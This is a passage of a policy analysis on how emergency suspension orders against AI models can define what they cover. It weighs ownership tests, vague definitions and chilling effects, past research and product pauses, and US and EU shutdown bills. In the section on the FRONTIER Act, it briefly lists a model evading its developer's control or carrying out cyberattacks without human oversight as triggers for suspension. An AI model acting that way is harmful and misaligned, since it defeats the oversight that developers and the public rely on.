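The TikTok law, which Congress passed in April 2024, covers companies based on who controls them. It names TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, and also covers companies that either of them owns or controls, and any subsidiary or successor that a foreign adversary controls. A foreign stake of 20% can be enough to count as control. ByteDance could free TikTok from the law by selling it, but only if the President found that foreign control had ended and that the American business would have no continuing operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation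 on the video recommendation algorithm.

An ownership threshold is easy to check, but owners can keep their stake just below it. In January 2026 ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture and kept 19.9% of it. The venture licensed ByteDance's algorithm and agreed to retrain it on American users' data. President Trump had approved the arrangement, though critics doubted that it ended cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm.

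The table applies both patterns to Company X. The TikTok column replaces control by a foreign adversary with control by X or its owners.

| What X does | "Company X must stop" | Kaspersky pattern: anything X or its affiliates made, under any brand | TikTok pattern: X, companies under its control, and successors under the same control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases A through a subsidiary | Arguable | Covered | Covered |
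| Hires a contractor to train a model X designed | Arguable | Covered | Covered if X controls the contractor or runs the service |
| Licenses A to an independent reseller | Not covered if the reseller runs it | Covered | Not covered if the reseller runs it |
| Sells A's weights to an independent buyer | Not covered | Covered | Not covered once all ties end |
| Moves A to a new company with the same owners | Arguable | Covered | Covered |

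The Kaspersky pattern suits an order about a danger in the model, because A stays covered no matter who sells it. However, its phrase "in part" is too broad, since it could cover a product containing a few lines of X's code. The TikTok pattern suits an order about the people in charge, because it stops covering the model once they are gone. A buyer that relies on X for updates and safety fixes still has ties to X, so officials should check who will maintain the model after a sale.

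### Model A, the hospital and the rival

An order against the developer of Model A covers the model without anyone having to test it or compare weights, but it also stops every other product the developer sells. If the government's only evidence is that Model A can write attacks on software, the order should name only that model. An order against the developer makes sense if, for example, thieves have repeatedly copied weights from its servers, because its next model would also be at risk of theft.

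If A's developer hosts the hospital model, an order to stop offering models shuts it down, even though the hospital has done nothing wrong. If the hospital runs its own copy, the Kaspersky pattern covers the copy because A's developer made most of it, but the TikTok pattern does not. A size class based only on revenue might count a large hospital group that had fine-tuned A as a large AI developer, because such groups earn well over $500 million a year. SB 53 avoids this by also requiring the company to have trained a frontier model.

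An order against A's developer leaves the rival model on sale. An order covering a class of developers defined by size might leave it out too. At the prices used earlier, the rival's training run of 2 × 10^25 operations would cost about $28 million, so its developer's revenue and research spending could be far below every threshold in these laws and proposals. If the rival belongs to a very large company, a size class covers it, along with the video generator and every other harmless model that large companies make.

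## Vague definitions and the withdrawal of unrelated products

A suspension order can also lead firms to withdraw products it does not cover. A firm that is unsure whether the order covers its product may choose to lose some sales rather than risk a penalty. Lawyers call this a chilling effect.

### Why a firm withdraws a lawful product

Suppose an order suspends "Model A and related systems". The maker of the transcription app has already switched to another model, but A wrote some of the app's code, and the maker's lawyers see a 2% chance that the app counts as a related system. The app earns $2 million a month after costs. The penalty for keeping a covered system on sale is $10 million a day, and the order lasts 30 days. If the maker keeps selling the app, its expected loss is:

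chance of coverage × daily penalty × days = 0.02 × $10 million × 30 = $6 million

Withdrawing the app for the month costs $2 million. The expected cost of keeping it available is higher unless the chance that the order covers it is below about 0.67%, and few lawyers would promise that a legal risk is that small. The maker therefore withdraws the app, although it is 98% likely to be lawful.

The calculation is rough. Some customers who leave during the month will never come back, which makes withdrawal more expensive. A firm may also expect officials to warn it before they impose a penalty, which makes keeping the product on sale cheaper. But a manager who could go to prison will probably be more cautious than the average figures suggest.

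Because the penalty is the same for every product, a firm's decision depends heavily on what the product earns. If a product has a 2% chance of being covered, the firm is better off withdrawing it if it earns less than $6 million a month. A vague order therefore tends to remove small, specialised products and leave popular ones on sale, regardless of which are more dangerous.

A firm's wealth also affects whether it withdraws a product. If the app is its maker's only business and is worth $100 million, a $300 million penalty would bankrupt the company, but the owners would lose only the $100 million. Their expected loss is $2 million, the same as a month's earnings, so they have no financial reason to stop selling. A large company with an identical app could lose the full $300 million. Rich, careful companies are therefore likely to withdraw first, and their customers may move to firms with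 less to lose.

### Investors, cloud hosts and insurers

The companies a product depends on often earn much less from it than its maker does. Suppose the same penalty applies to anyone who hosts a covered system, and a cloud company earns $60,000 a month from hosting the app.

| Company | Monthly earnings from the product | Chance of coverage above which withdrawal is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| The app's cloud host | $60,000 | 0.02% |
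| The app's maker | $2 million | 0.67% |
| The maker of a popular chatbot | $50 million | 17% |

The host should drop the app if it thinks the chance that the order covers the app is greater than 1 in 5,000. Even a maker willing to take the risk could then be unable to find a host.

Investors commonly ask a start-up's lawyers to confirm that its business is lawful. If the lawyers can't because a suspension order defines the covered systems vaguely, the investors may wait until the order ends, and a start-up that needs money sooner may drop the product to secure the investment. After the June order on Anthropic's models, the four House members who wrote to Lutnick listed investors among those the precedent could affect. They also asked what guidance developers could use to assess whether their systems might be next, according to the letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo.

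Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and a new kind of order has no claims history. An insurer may therefore exclude such orders from its policies. A hospital that requires its suppliers to have full cover would then have to find another product.

### Vagueness, breadth and missing facts

A definition is vague if people who know all the facts about a product still cannot tell whether it is covered, as with "systems related to Model A". It is too broad if it clearly covers many harmless products. "All software that contains a neural network" is fairly clear, but much too broad for almost any purpose.

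Officials can fix a vague definition by explaining what its words mean. If a definition is too broad, they have to narrow it. Explaining it would only confirm that harmless products must be suspended, and may increase withdrawals among firms that had hoped for a narrower reading.

Firms also withdraw products because they lack the facts to apply a definition. In June Anthropic knew what "foreign person" meant, but not which of its users were foreign. A contractor checking for products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" may know neither what the phrase means nor which models its supplier used.

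From outside, a product withdrawn for any of these reasons looks the same, so the evidence on chilling needs some care.

### The 2014 pause on virus research

On 17 October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs in government laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities. In *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, defined the affected projects as those that "reasonably may be anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or better able to spread between them through the air.

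Scientists do experiments because they don't know the results, so they had to guess both what would happen and what an official would think they should have expected. Even the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* described the test differently, telling members of Congress that it depended on the intent of the research. Under that reading, a scientist who expected a virus to become more transmissible, but was not trying to make it so, could have continued.

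NIH first identified 18 projects that might be covered and asked the scientists in charge to assess whether the pause applied, according to ASPR's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), a guide from the health department's emergency preparedness office. Some of the early confusion fits the definition of vagueness. In KBIA's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014), the flu researcher Yoshihiro Kawaoka said he needed guidance on whether several of his projects were covered. Another flu researcher, Stacey Schultz-Cherry, had received an order to stop work that included monitoring circulating flu viruses. The government had excluded most work on natural viruses from the pause, and its November guide confirmed that monitoring should generally continue.

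The main problem with the pause on MERS research was the breadth of its definition. Scientists were altering the MERS virus to make mice ill so they could test drugs and vaccines on them. Mice are mammals, so the definition's plain meaning covered this work. But the coronavirus researcher Ralph Baric explained in WFDD's *How Tilt Toward Safety Stopped Scientists Virus Research* that adapting these viruses to mice makes them less able to infect human cells.

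Baric wanted to resume his own experiments, but Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert who had welcomed the pause, also thought it reasonable to lift it for coronaviruses. Two months after the pause began, NIH exempted five MERS mouse studies and two flu studies, as KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reported.

The government planned a 12-month review but did not lift the pause until December 2017. NIH director Francis Collins then counted 21 paused studies, 10 of which had eventually received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

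An official could grant an exemption only after finding that the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security, and dangerous research can meet that test. The 10 exemptions among the 21 therefore do not show that the definition was wrong in those cases. The counts also leave out any proposals that scientists decided not to write.

The comparison with AI firms is also imperfect because NIH controlled the money and decided many of the cases itself, and the scientists did not face daily penalties for continuing. The episode is good evidence that experts can struggle to apply such a definition, but it doesn't show how many products private firms would withdraw.

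### The 2025 order on dangerous research

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". It covers research on any infectious agent or toxin if the research could have significant societal consequences and seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ resistant to treatment. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described the order's definition as both clearer and broader. A definition can be both, but "significant societal consequences" leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

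Before the government had written any guidance, NIH's *Implementation Update* told researchers to look for "potential" dangerous research in their own projects. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, later counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants, 12 of which NIH had flagged under the category that covers resistance to treatment. Tuberculosis researchers study resistance because they need drugs that overcome it. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 grants for possible suspension, though it is unclear how many concerned tuberculosis.

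Scientific societies led by the American Society for Microbiology protested that the suspended grants included research essential to public health. The societies represent people with an interest in the funding, but they can cite particular grants.

NIH's account suggests that an instruction to be cautious mattered at least as much as the definition. In a statement that OncoDaily reposted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that staff at its infectious disease institute had identified projects that could fall under the definition, then removed those they judged to be outside it. Memoli overruled them and ordered the full list to be submitted for a temporary pause. The staff evidently thought they could apply the definition. Clearer wording would not have protected the projects they removed, because Memoli wanted to pause everything potentially covered.

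The government published a new policy on 28 July 2026, almost 15 months after the order. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* calls it a "single, clear standard". Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that the policy bases oversight on the potential consequences of research instead of a limited list of pathogens. One policy is simpler than several, but scientists can check a list of pathogens more easily than they can predict the consequences of their research.

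### The 42 unclear systems in the appliedAI study

Unclear definitions in drafts of the EU AI Act made many AI systems hard to classify. In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes business use of AI, tried to classify 106 systems under the drafts. It judged 19 to be high-risk and 44 low-risk, and thought one might be prohibited, but could not classify the other 42 (40%). The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, while the European Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

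A few phrases caused much of the doubt. For example, the drafts treated software that allocates tasks to workers as high-risk, but appliedAI could not tell how allocating a task differed from recommending one. Seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear, compared with only one of the 14 marketing and sales systems. Clarifying a handful of terms could have settled many of the unclear cases.

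The study offers weaker evidence that the doubt drove products off the market. It assumes that companies would treat an unclear system as high-risk to be safe, and mentions sellers' reports that customers were reluctant to use AI that might be high-risk. It did not count cancelled purchases or withdrawn products. appliedAI also acknowledges that most of the unclear systems could turn out to be low-risk, judging by its discussions with EU institutions.

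It developed its method with partner companies and wants to speed up AI adoption, so it had some interest in finding the law unclear. A specialist might also have been able to classify some of the 42 systems. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) points out that classifying a system under the Act takes legal, technical and industry expertise, which a small firm may not have.

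The 40% figure does not describe the Act as adopted, because the final text added the exceptions in Article 6(3). A later study of 628 German start-ups, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, calls the legal categories well defined. Firms have still had to wait for examples, because the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines. The Commission issued a draft in May, which Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) describes as containing general principles and a list of examples.

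### China's rules on humanlike AI

In July 2026, companies in China withdrew AI products. In December 2025, the government had published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality, thinking and communication and engages in "emotional interaction". Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that this definition could describe nearly every public chatbot.

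They also reported a more precise definition proposed by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing. Under his proposal, an AI system would count as engaging in emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: it actively recognised the user's emotions, the results affected its answers, and it replied in a structured empathetic style. Engineers could check the first two from the system's design, but the third would still require judgement.

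The final rules, issued in April, are narrower than the draft. They cover emotional interaction only if it is "ongoing", and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists exclusions for customer service, answering factual questions, work assistants, education and research. Those exclusions apply only if the service avoids ongoing emotional interaction. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* calls the meaning of that phrase murky and says the rules leave much of the judgement to companies.

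ByteDance's AI app, Doubao, had roughly 345 million monthly users in March, and Alibaba's, Qwen, had roughly 166 million. In early July both companies announced that they would remove user-created characters, and both had done so by 15 July, when the rules took effect. Tencent had already removed a similar feature. Users lost tutors and assistants as well as companions, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China's new rules bite* (2026). A character that teaches English seems to fall under the rules' exclusion for education, unless the pupil also starts confiding in it.

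Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, reports that the companies cited uncertainty about the rules, and that regulators had not yet published detailed standards. However, The Next Web reports that Doubao's notice to users gave "product function adjustments" as the reason. Neither company answered Caixin's questions, according to *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026).

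Vague definitions could plausibly explain why the tutors were removed, but they don't explain the removal of the romantic companions well, because the rules plainly cover those. ByteDance and Alibaba may have decided that the new duties were too much trouble in a general app. The rules require companies to keep virtual partners away from minors, detect users who become dependent, and intervene when someone is suicidal. ByteDance directed its users to Maoxiang, its separate app for AI characters, so its withdrawal was at least as much a relocation as a closure.

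The fines do little to explain why companies withdrew unrelated products. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only when a violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm. Officials can also suspend new registrations or order a service to stop, which is a more serious threat to a company as large as ByteDance. They can also pressure app stores, which must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it.

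Just Security reports that smaller apps kept running. This fits the idea that firms with less to lose take more risks, though some of the apps' developers may have expected regulators to ignore them or may have met the new requirements.

The withdrawals hurt some users badly. For *'I still miss him'*, Fu (2026) interviewed a 24-year-old woman who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. But the regulators wanted to prevent emotional dependence, so they might regard ending such a relationship as a success. The loss of an English tutor is better evidence of a chilling effect, because nothing in the rules suggests that regulators wanted it withdrawn.

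### How far to believe predictions of chilling

Businesses have a reason to predict that a definition will force harmless products off the market, since the prediction may win them a narrower definition. A company can also blame a vague rule when it withdraws a product that was losing money. Officials who wrote the rule have a reason to play down its harms and may dismiss every complaint as lobbying.

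Firms' actions are better evidence than their predictions. If a company withdraws a product only where the order applies, and brings it back soon after officials confirm that it is lawful, legal doubt was probably the cause. If the product never returns, the company may have had other reasons. A specific request for guidance is more convincing than a general warning. During the 2014 pause, according to KRCU, the virologist Ron Fouchier asked the government to define the experiments of concern better so that he could continue the others. Officials could have answered him and seen whether he resumed work.

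### What courts require of a definition

In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the US Supreme Court gave three objections to vague laws. They punish people who had no fair warning, allow arbitrary enforcement, and, when they affect speech, lead people to avoid lawful speech too. The Court still upheld the law in that case, which banned noise that disturbed classes in a nearby school, because the school setting made clear what it prohibited. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court explained that courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, partly because companies can get advice and ask the regulator what a rule means. A firm with 90 minutes to comply has little chance to get advice or an answer from the regulator.

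In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's findings that Fox and ABC had broken its indecency rules by airing brief swearing and nudity. The networks lacked fair notice because the broadcasts came before the Commission announced that its rules now covered such brief moments. The Court did not decide whether the new policy was itself too vague. By the same reasoning, if officials decide on the tenth day of a suspension that "related systems" includes transcription apps, they should not penalise an app's maker for keeping it available during the first nine days.

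US federal courts must be more exact when they issue injunctions, which are orders to do something or stop doing it. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to describe the forbidden acts "in reasonable detail" and without referring to another document. For example, a judge could not order a firm to stop selling "the systems described in the Secretary's letter". The rule does not bind the Commerce Department, but it would apply if the government asked a judge to enforce a suspension by injunction.

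The EU principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear and precise and their effects to be predictable, especially when the rules impose burdens. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about fines for a price-fixing cartel, the Court of Justice accepted that a law can be foreseeable even if a business needs legal advice to work out its consequences.

### A clear line without an explanation

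A clear definition can still fail in court. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In response, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling and defined "deepwater" as depths of more than 500 feet.

Hornbeck, a company whose ships served the rigs, sued along with others. In June 2010, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the suspension in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*. He observed that the 500-foot figure appeared nowhere in the department's safety report, in which deep water seemed to start at 1,000 feet. He also thought the department had not explained why one rig's failure justified stopping all the others.

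Every rig operator knows how deep the water is, so nobody had to guess whether the suspension applied. The judge objected that the line seemed arbitrary and the suspension too broad. He relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. An official who suspends all models above 10^25 operations could face a similar challenge if the evidence on file concerned only models above 10^26.

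The ruling gave the drillers limited relief because the department issued a new suspension in July that stopped much of the same drilling. The new suspension was based on the type of rig and its safety equipment instead of water depth, and the department lifted it in October. So a court can require a better explanation for a suspension without making the government cover fewer products.

### The case for leaving the wording open

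Some vagueness may be useful. In *Rules versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, which settle in advance what the law covers, from standards, which leave more for an official or judge to decide afterward. A speed limit of 60 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Rules generally take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule makes most sense when the same situation arises often. A standard may therefore suit a suspension order that affects a few firms for a month and that an official has to write overnight.

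A standard is also harder to evade than an exact rule such as a compute limit, which a developer can escape by training just below it. If an order covers "systems with substantially the same ability to attack software", the developer will be much less sure how much it must change a model to escape the order. Tax lawyers make a similar argument for broad laws against tax avoidance, because advisers can design a transaction around almost any exact rule. On this view, the government wants firms to stay well away from what is prohibited.

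But an honest firm faces the same uncertainty as an evader and may have less reason to take the risk. At the penalty used earlier, a company with a product earning $50 million a month would keep selling it until the chance that the order covered it passed 17%, while the transcription app's maker would stop at 0.67%. The standard could therefore remove the harmless app and leave on sale a product that is far more likely to be covered.

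Quick rulings could reduce this problem while keeping the open wording. If an official answered within three days, the app's maker would lose about $200,000 in earnings instead of $2 million. The maker would still withdraw the app while it waited, because each day on sale would bring in about $67,000 against an expected penalty of $200,000. To keep the app available, the government would also have to waive penalties for the waiting period, at least for firms that had described their products honestly.

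If a hundred app makers are unsure what "related systems" means, they probably share the same doubt, so the order may well cover all of their apps or none. A single published ruling would give all of them an answer they could act on.

Officials have not always ruled quickly. NIH took two months to exempt seven studies, and Chinese regulators had not published detailed standards when ByteDance and Alibaba removed their users' characters. An official may also rule that every doubtful product is covered, since people would blame her for a disaster but probably not for a missing transcription app. A deadline helps only if the order specifies what happens when she misses it. If a product is already on sale and there is no evidence that it is dangerous, the order could let the firm keep selling it until she rules against it.

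## Combining definitions in one order

Every definition examined so far gets at least one of the seven test cases wrong. A government can combine several of them by using both a statute and an order. The statute defines an outer class by training compute or by the developer's size, and firms can work out for themselves whether they are in it. Firms in the class must test and report, but the statute doesn't require them to stop selling anything. An official can then order the suspension of particular models in the class after finding them dangerous.

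Suppose 200 large models exist and ten are dangerous. The statute's outer class contains 60 models, including nine of the dangerous ones. Testers examine the 60, identify eight of the nine, and wrongly flag two harmless models, so the order suspends ten models. Suspending the whole outer class would have stopped 51 harmless models instead of two. With two teams and three weeks per test campaign, as assumed earlier, testing 60 models takes 90 weeks and testing all 200 takes 300. Even 90 weeks is too long in an emergency, so officials would have to start with the models they have some evidence about.

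The tenth dangerous model is outside the outer class, so officials cannot suspend it, whatever the evidence. A legislature should therefore set the outer line lower than it would set a line that triggered suspension, or let officials add individual models that fall below it, as the European Commission can.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The broadest class in the FRONTIER Act is every general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Section 8 of the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on such a model if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

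A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

- give help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
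- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Model A could plausibly meet this definition. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage. But the words "single incident" exclude a lot of ordinary crime. If 2,000 criminals each used A to steal $1 million, the losses would reach $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

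"Imminent" may require less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk must be close even if the harm is not. An official could argue that any publicly sold model that can write such attacks is a present risk, even if nobody has planned an attack. A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost redundant.

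The definition also affects the argument Anthropic made in June, that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. The bill excludes information that people can get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore defend its model by showing that a textbook contains similar information, but probably not by showing that a rival's chatbot provides it.

The Secretary can limit an order to particular people, uses or means of access, or make it depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. For example, he could suspend Model A except when it is used behind a proven filter. He could also exempt listed organisations from the start, whereas Lutnick needed a second letter to do so. Every order must name the developer and the models, describe what creates the risk, and state what would end the suspension.

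The Secretary can begin with a provisional order before making a full finding. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. A model could therefore be off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a second finding, whereas the June order lasted 18 days.

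The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted separately. Wilful violation could also bring a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. For six weeks, the developer of a harmless model might therefore be able to appeal only to the department that suspended the model.

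The Secretary might also struggle to find the evidence. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, points out that the bill provides no subpoena or other investigative powers. It estimates that only about five companies are large enough to need an outside verifier.

### Anthropic's draft, the Kill Switch Act and Article 93

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to suspend the model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the only causes that count are a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act includes.

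Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says Anthropic's draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. In June Commerce needed only a letter, while the draft would require a judge and bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act would also rule out other routes, making section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In exchange, it would let the Secretary act quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports another complaint about Anthropic's draft, that it lets evaluators certify themselves and so might reward the cheapest and least demanding ones.

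Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but still "pretty reasonable". In comments that Zvi reproduces in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock acknowledges that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit the shutdown power if they distrusted the executive branch. Zvi thinks Anthropic was protecting its business. Both explanations could be right, since Anthropic would benefit from a weaker power and a federal judge had found in August that the government unlawfully retaliated against it.

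Requiring a judge's approval need not cause much delay, because federal courts can grant temporary restraining orders within hours. The short list of causes and the need to prove imminent harm on that scale are probably bigger obstacles, since an official who has one demonstration of an attack may be unable to meet either requirement. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describing a simpler aim. He wants Commerce to be able to make a request to a court, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. A clause in those words would be much easier to apply than the leaked one.

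The AI Kill Switch Act lets the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), its outer class covers systems that cost over $100 million to train at US cloud prices. An operator offering the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At the prices used earlier, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, and it will buy more as computing gets cheaper. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, a model in its first year on sale could never meet it, however dangerous it was. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face.

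The European Union already has a power of this kind. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first discuss the problem with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments, the Commission may make them binding. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

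| Power | Outer class | What officials must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | General-purpose models above 10^26 operations | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models from developers above a revenue or spending line, as in its June framework | Imminent harm on the same scale, from a listed cause | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
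| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems above a training cost and a revenue line | A covered incident | Homeland Security |
| Article 93 | General-purpose models | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | European Commission |

Article 93 gives officials the most freedom because it sets no minimum number of deaths and no expiry date for a withdrawal. However, it deals with models on the market, so it is poorly suited to stopping a training run or a developer's internal tests.

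### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The Commission has had its Article 93 power since 2 August 2026, but none of the American proposals had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representative Trahan was rewriting it and published an outline on 19 November, but had not released new text a week later. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that she might go ahead without Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, who had not agreed to the changes.

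Ted Lieu wanted the House to pass his Kill Switch Act before Congress ended on 3 January, when unpassed bills lapse. Anthropic had promised to rewrite the parts of its draft that override state laws. Senate negotiators had discussed letting the federal government block the release of unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

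### Derivatives and the people who hold them

Under the FRONTIER Act, an order covers a model's derivatives unless the order excludes them. An order on Model A would apply to any model made by changing A's weights, including by fine-tuning, compressing or merging them. It would also apply to any model developed after the order and trained "in substantial part" on A's outputs.

The date keeps the order from covering every model that ever learned from A, but it also allows a student that learned to write attacks from A last month to stay on sale. The phrase "in substantial part" will cause arguments too. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, at 5,000 tokens each, came to about 0.02% of the 18 trillion tokens on which Alibaba had trained its Qwen 2.5 models. That is a trivial share of the training text, yet the examples substantially improved the student's mathematics. A drafter should say whether "substantial"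 refers to the share of training text or the improvement in ability.

Another gap is in who the order binds. It binds the developer, its affiliates, their successors and assigns, and anyone who knowingly acts "in concert" with them. That deals with most of the ways Company X could restructure itself. But a hospital that runs its own altered copy of A, or a stranger who downloaded published weights, is hardly acting in concert with A's developer. The order would cover their models without clearly binding the hospital or the stranger. Congress could fix this by letting the Secretary bind anyone who holds a covered model and has received notice.

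An order should also state that a system's name, version number, advertising and terms of service do not affect whether it is covered. This is useful only if the order lists the facts that do affect coverage, such as whose weights a model contains and what it can do. Without such a list, an instruction to look at "substance" would be as vague as "related systems".

### Similarity clauses and drug law

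Some products built to evade an order share no weights with the suspended model, so a drafter may want to cover "substantially similar" models. American drug law has used that phrase since 1986, when Congress passed the Analogue Act because chemists were escaping bans by changing a few atoms in a listed drug. The Act treats certain unlisted substances like the most strictly controlled drugs when someone intends them for human consumption. Most courts require both a chemical structure substantially similar to a listed drug's and a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, but the effect can be one the seller only claimed or intended.

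The Act doesn't define "substantially similar". In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a drug called AET because expert chemists disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough, and the defendants could not have been expected to know. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered the case of a man who sold stimulants as "bath salts" labeled not for human consumption. It ruled that prosecutors had to prove he knew that the law controlled the substances, or knew the features that made them analogues. The Court thought this requirement reduced any problem of vagueness.

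The FRONTIER Act has a comparable protection for criminal cases, which require a wilful violation, but its civil penalty has no such requirement. If a suspension order used the word "similar", a firm could owe $10 million a day for selling a model that it honestly considered different.

Similar structure is also a poor criterion for AI. Nearly all large language models have the same basic architecture, so a clause about architecture would cover most of the industry. Similar weights are good evidence that one model was derived from another, but the rival model has its own weights. A similarity clause for AI therefore has to be based on ability, and it should specify the test and the qualifying score.

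In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration took a more exact approach by temporarily banning a class of fentanyl-related substances, defined by five ways of altering the fentanyl molecule. A chemist can check whether a substance fits this definition without knowing what it does to people. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that police and customs encounters with these substances had fallen by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. China's ban on the class in May 2019 may have contributed to the drop.

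Researchers complained that the ban put substances nobody had studied into the strictest legal category, which requires special registration and slows experiments. Some of these substances might be harmless, or might even counteract overdoses, as the antidote naloxone does. Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025 but simplified registration for some researchers. Meanwhile, dealers began selling nitazenes, strong opioids from a different chemical family that the definition did not cover.

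The fentanyl class closely resembles a definition by descent. It still covers a drug after small alterations, but it also covers harmless relatives and misses unrelated drugs with the same effect. Officials regulating AI have an advantage over drug officials because they can test a model's abilities in weeks without risking anyone's health, so they can cover derivatives at once and release the harmless ones from the order fairly soon.

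### Presumptions a firm can rebut

Officials can reasonably presume that an altered copy of Model A is dangerous until its holder shows otherwise. But they should have to test the rival model before treating it as dangerous, because it has no connection with A.

A presumption is fair only if firms can realistically rebut it. Since June 2022, US customs officials have presumed that goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour. An importer must disprove this by clear and convincing evidence, which very few have done. Most importers whose goods were released showed instead that no part of the goods came from Xinjiang. The holder of an altered copy of A cannot make the equivalent argument, because the copy does come from A.

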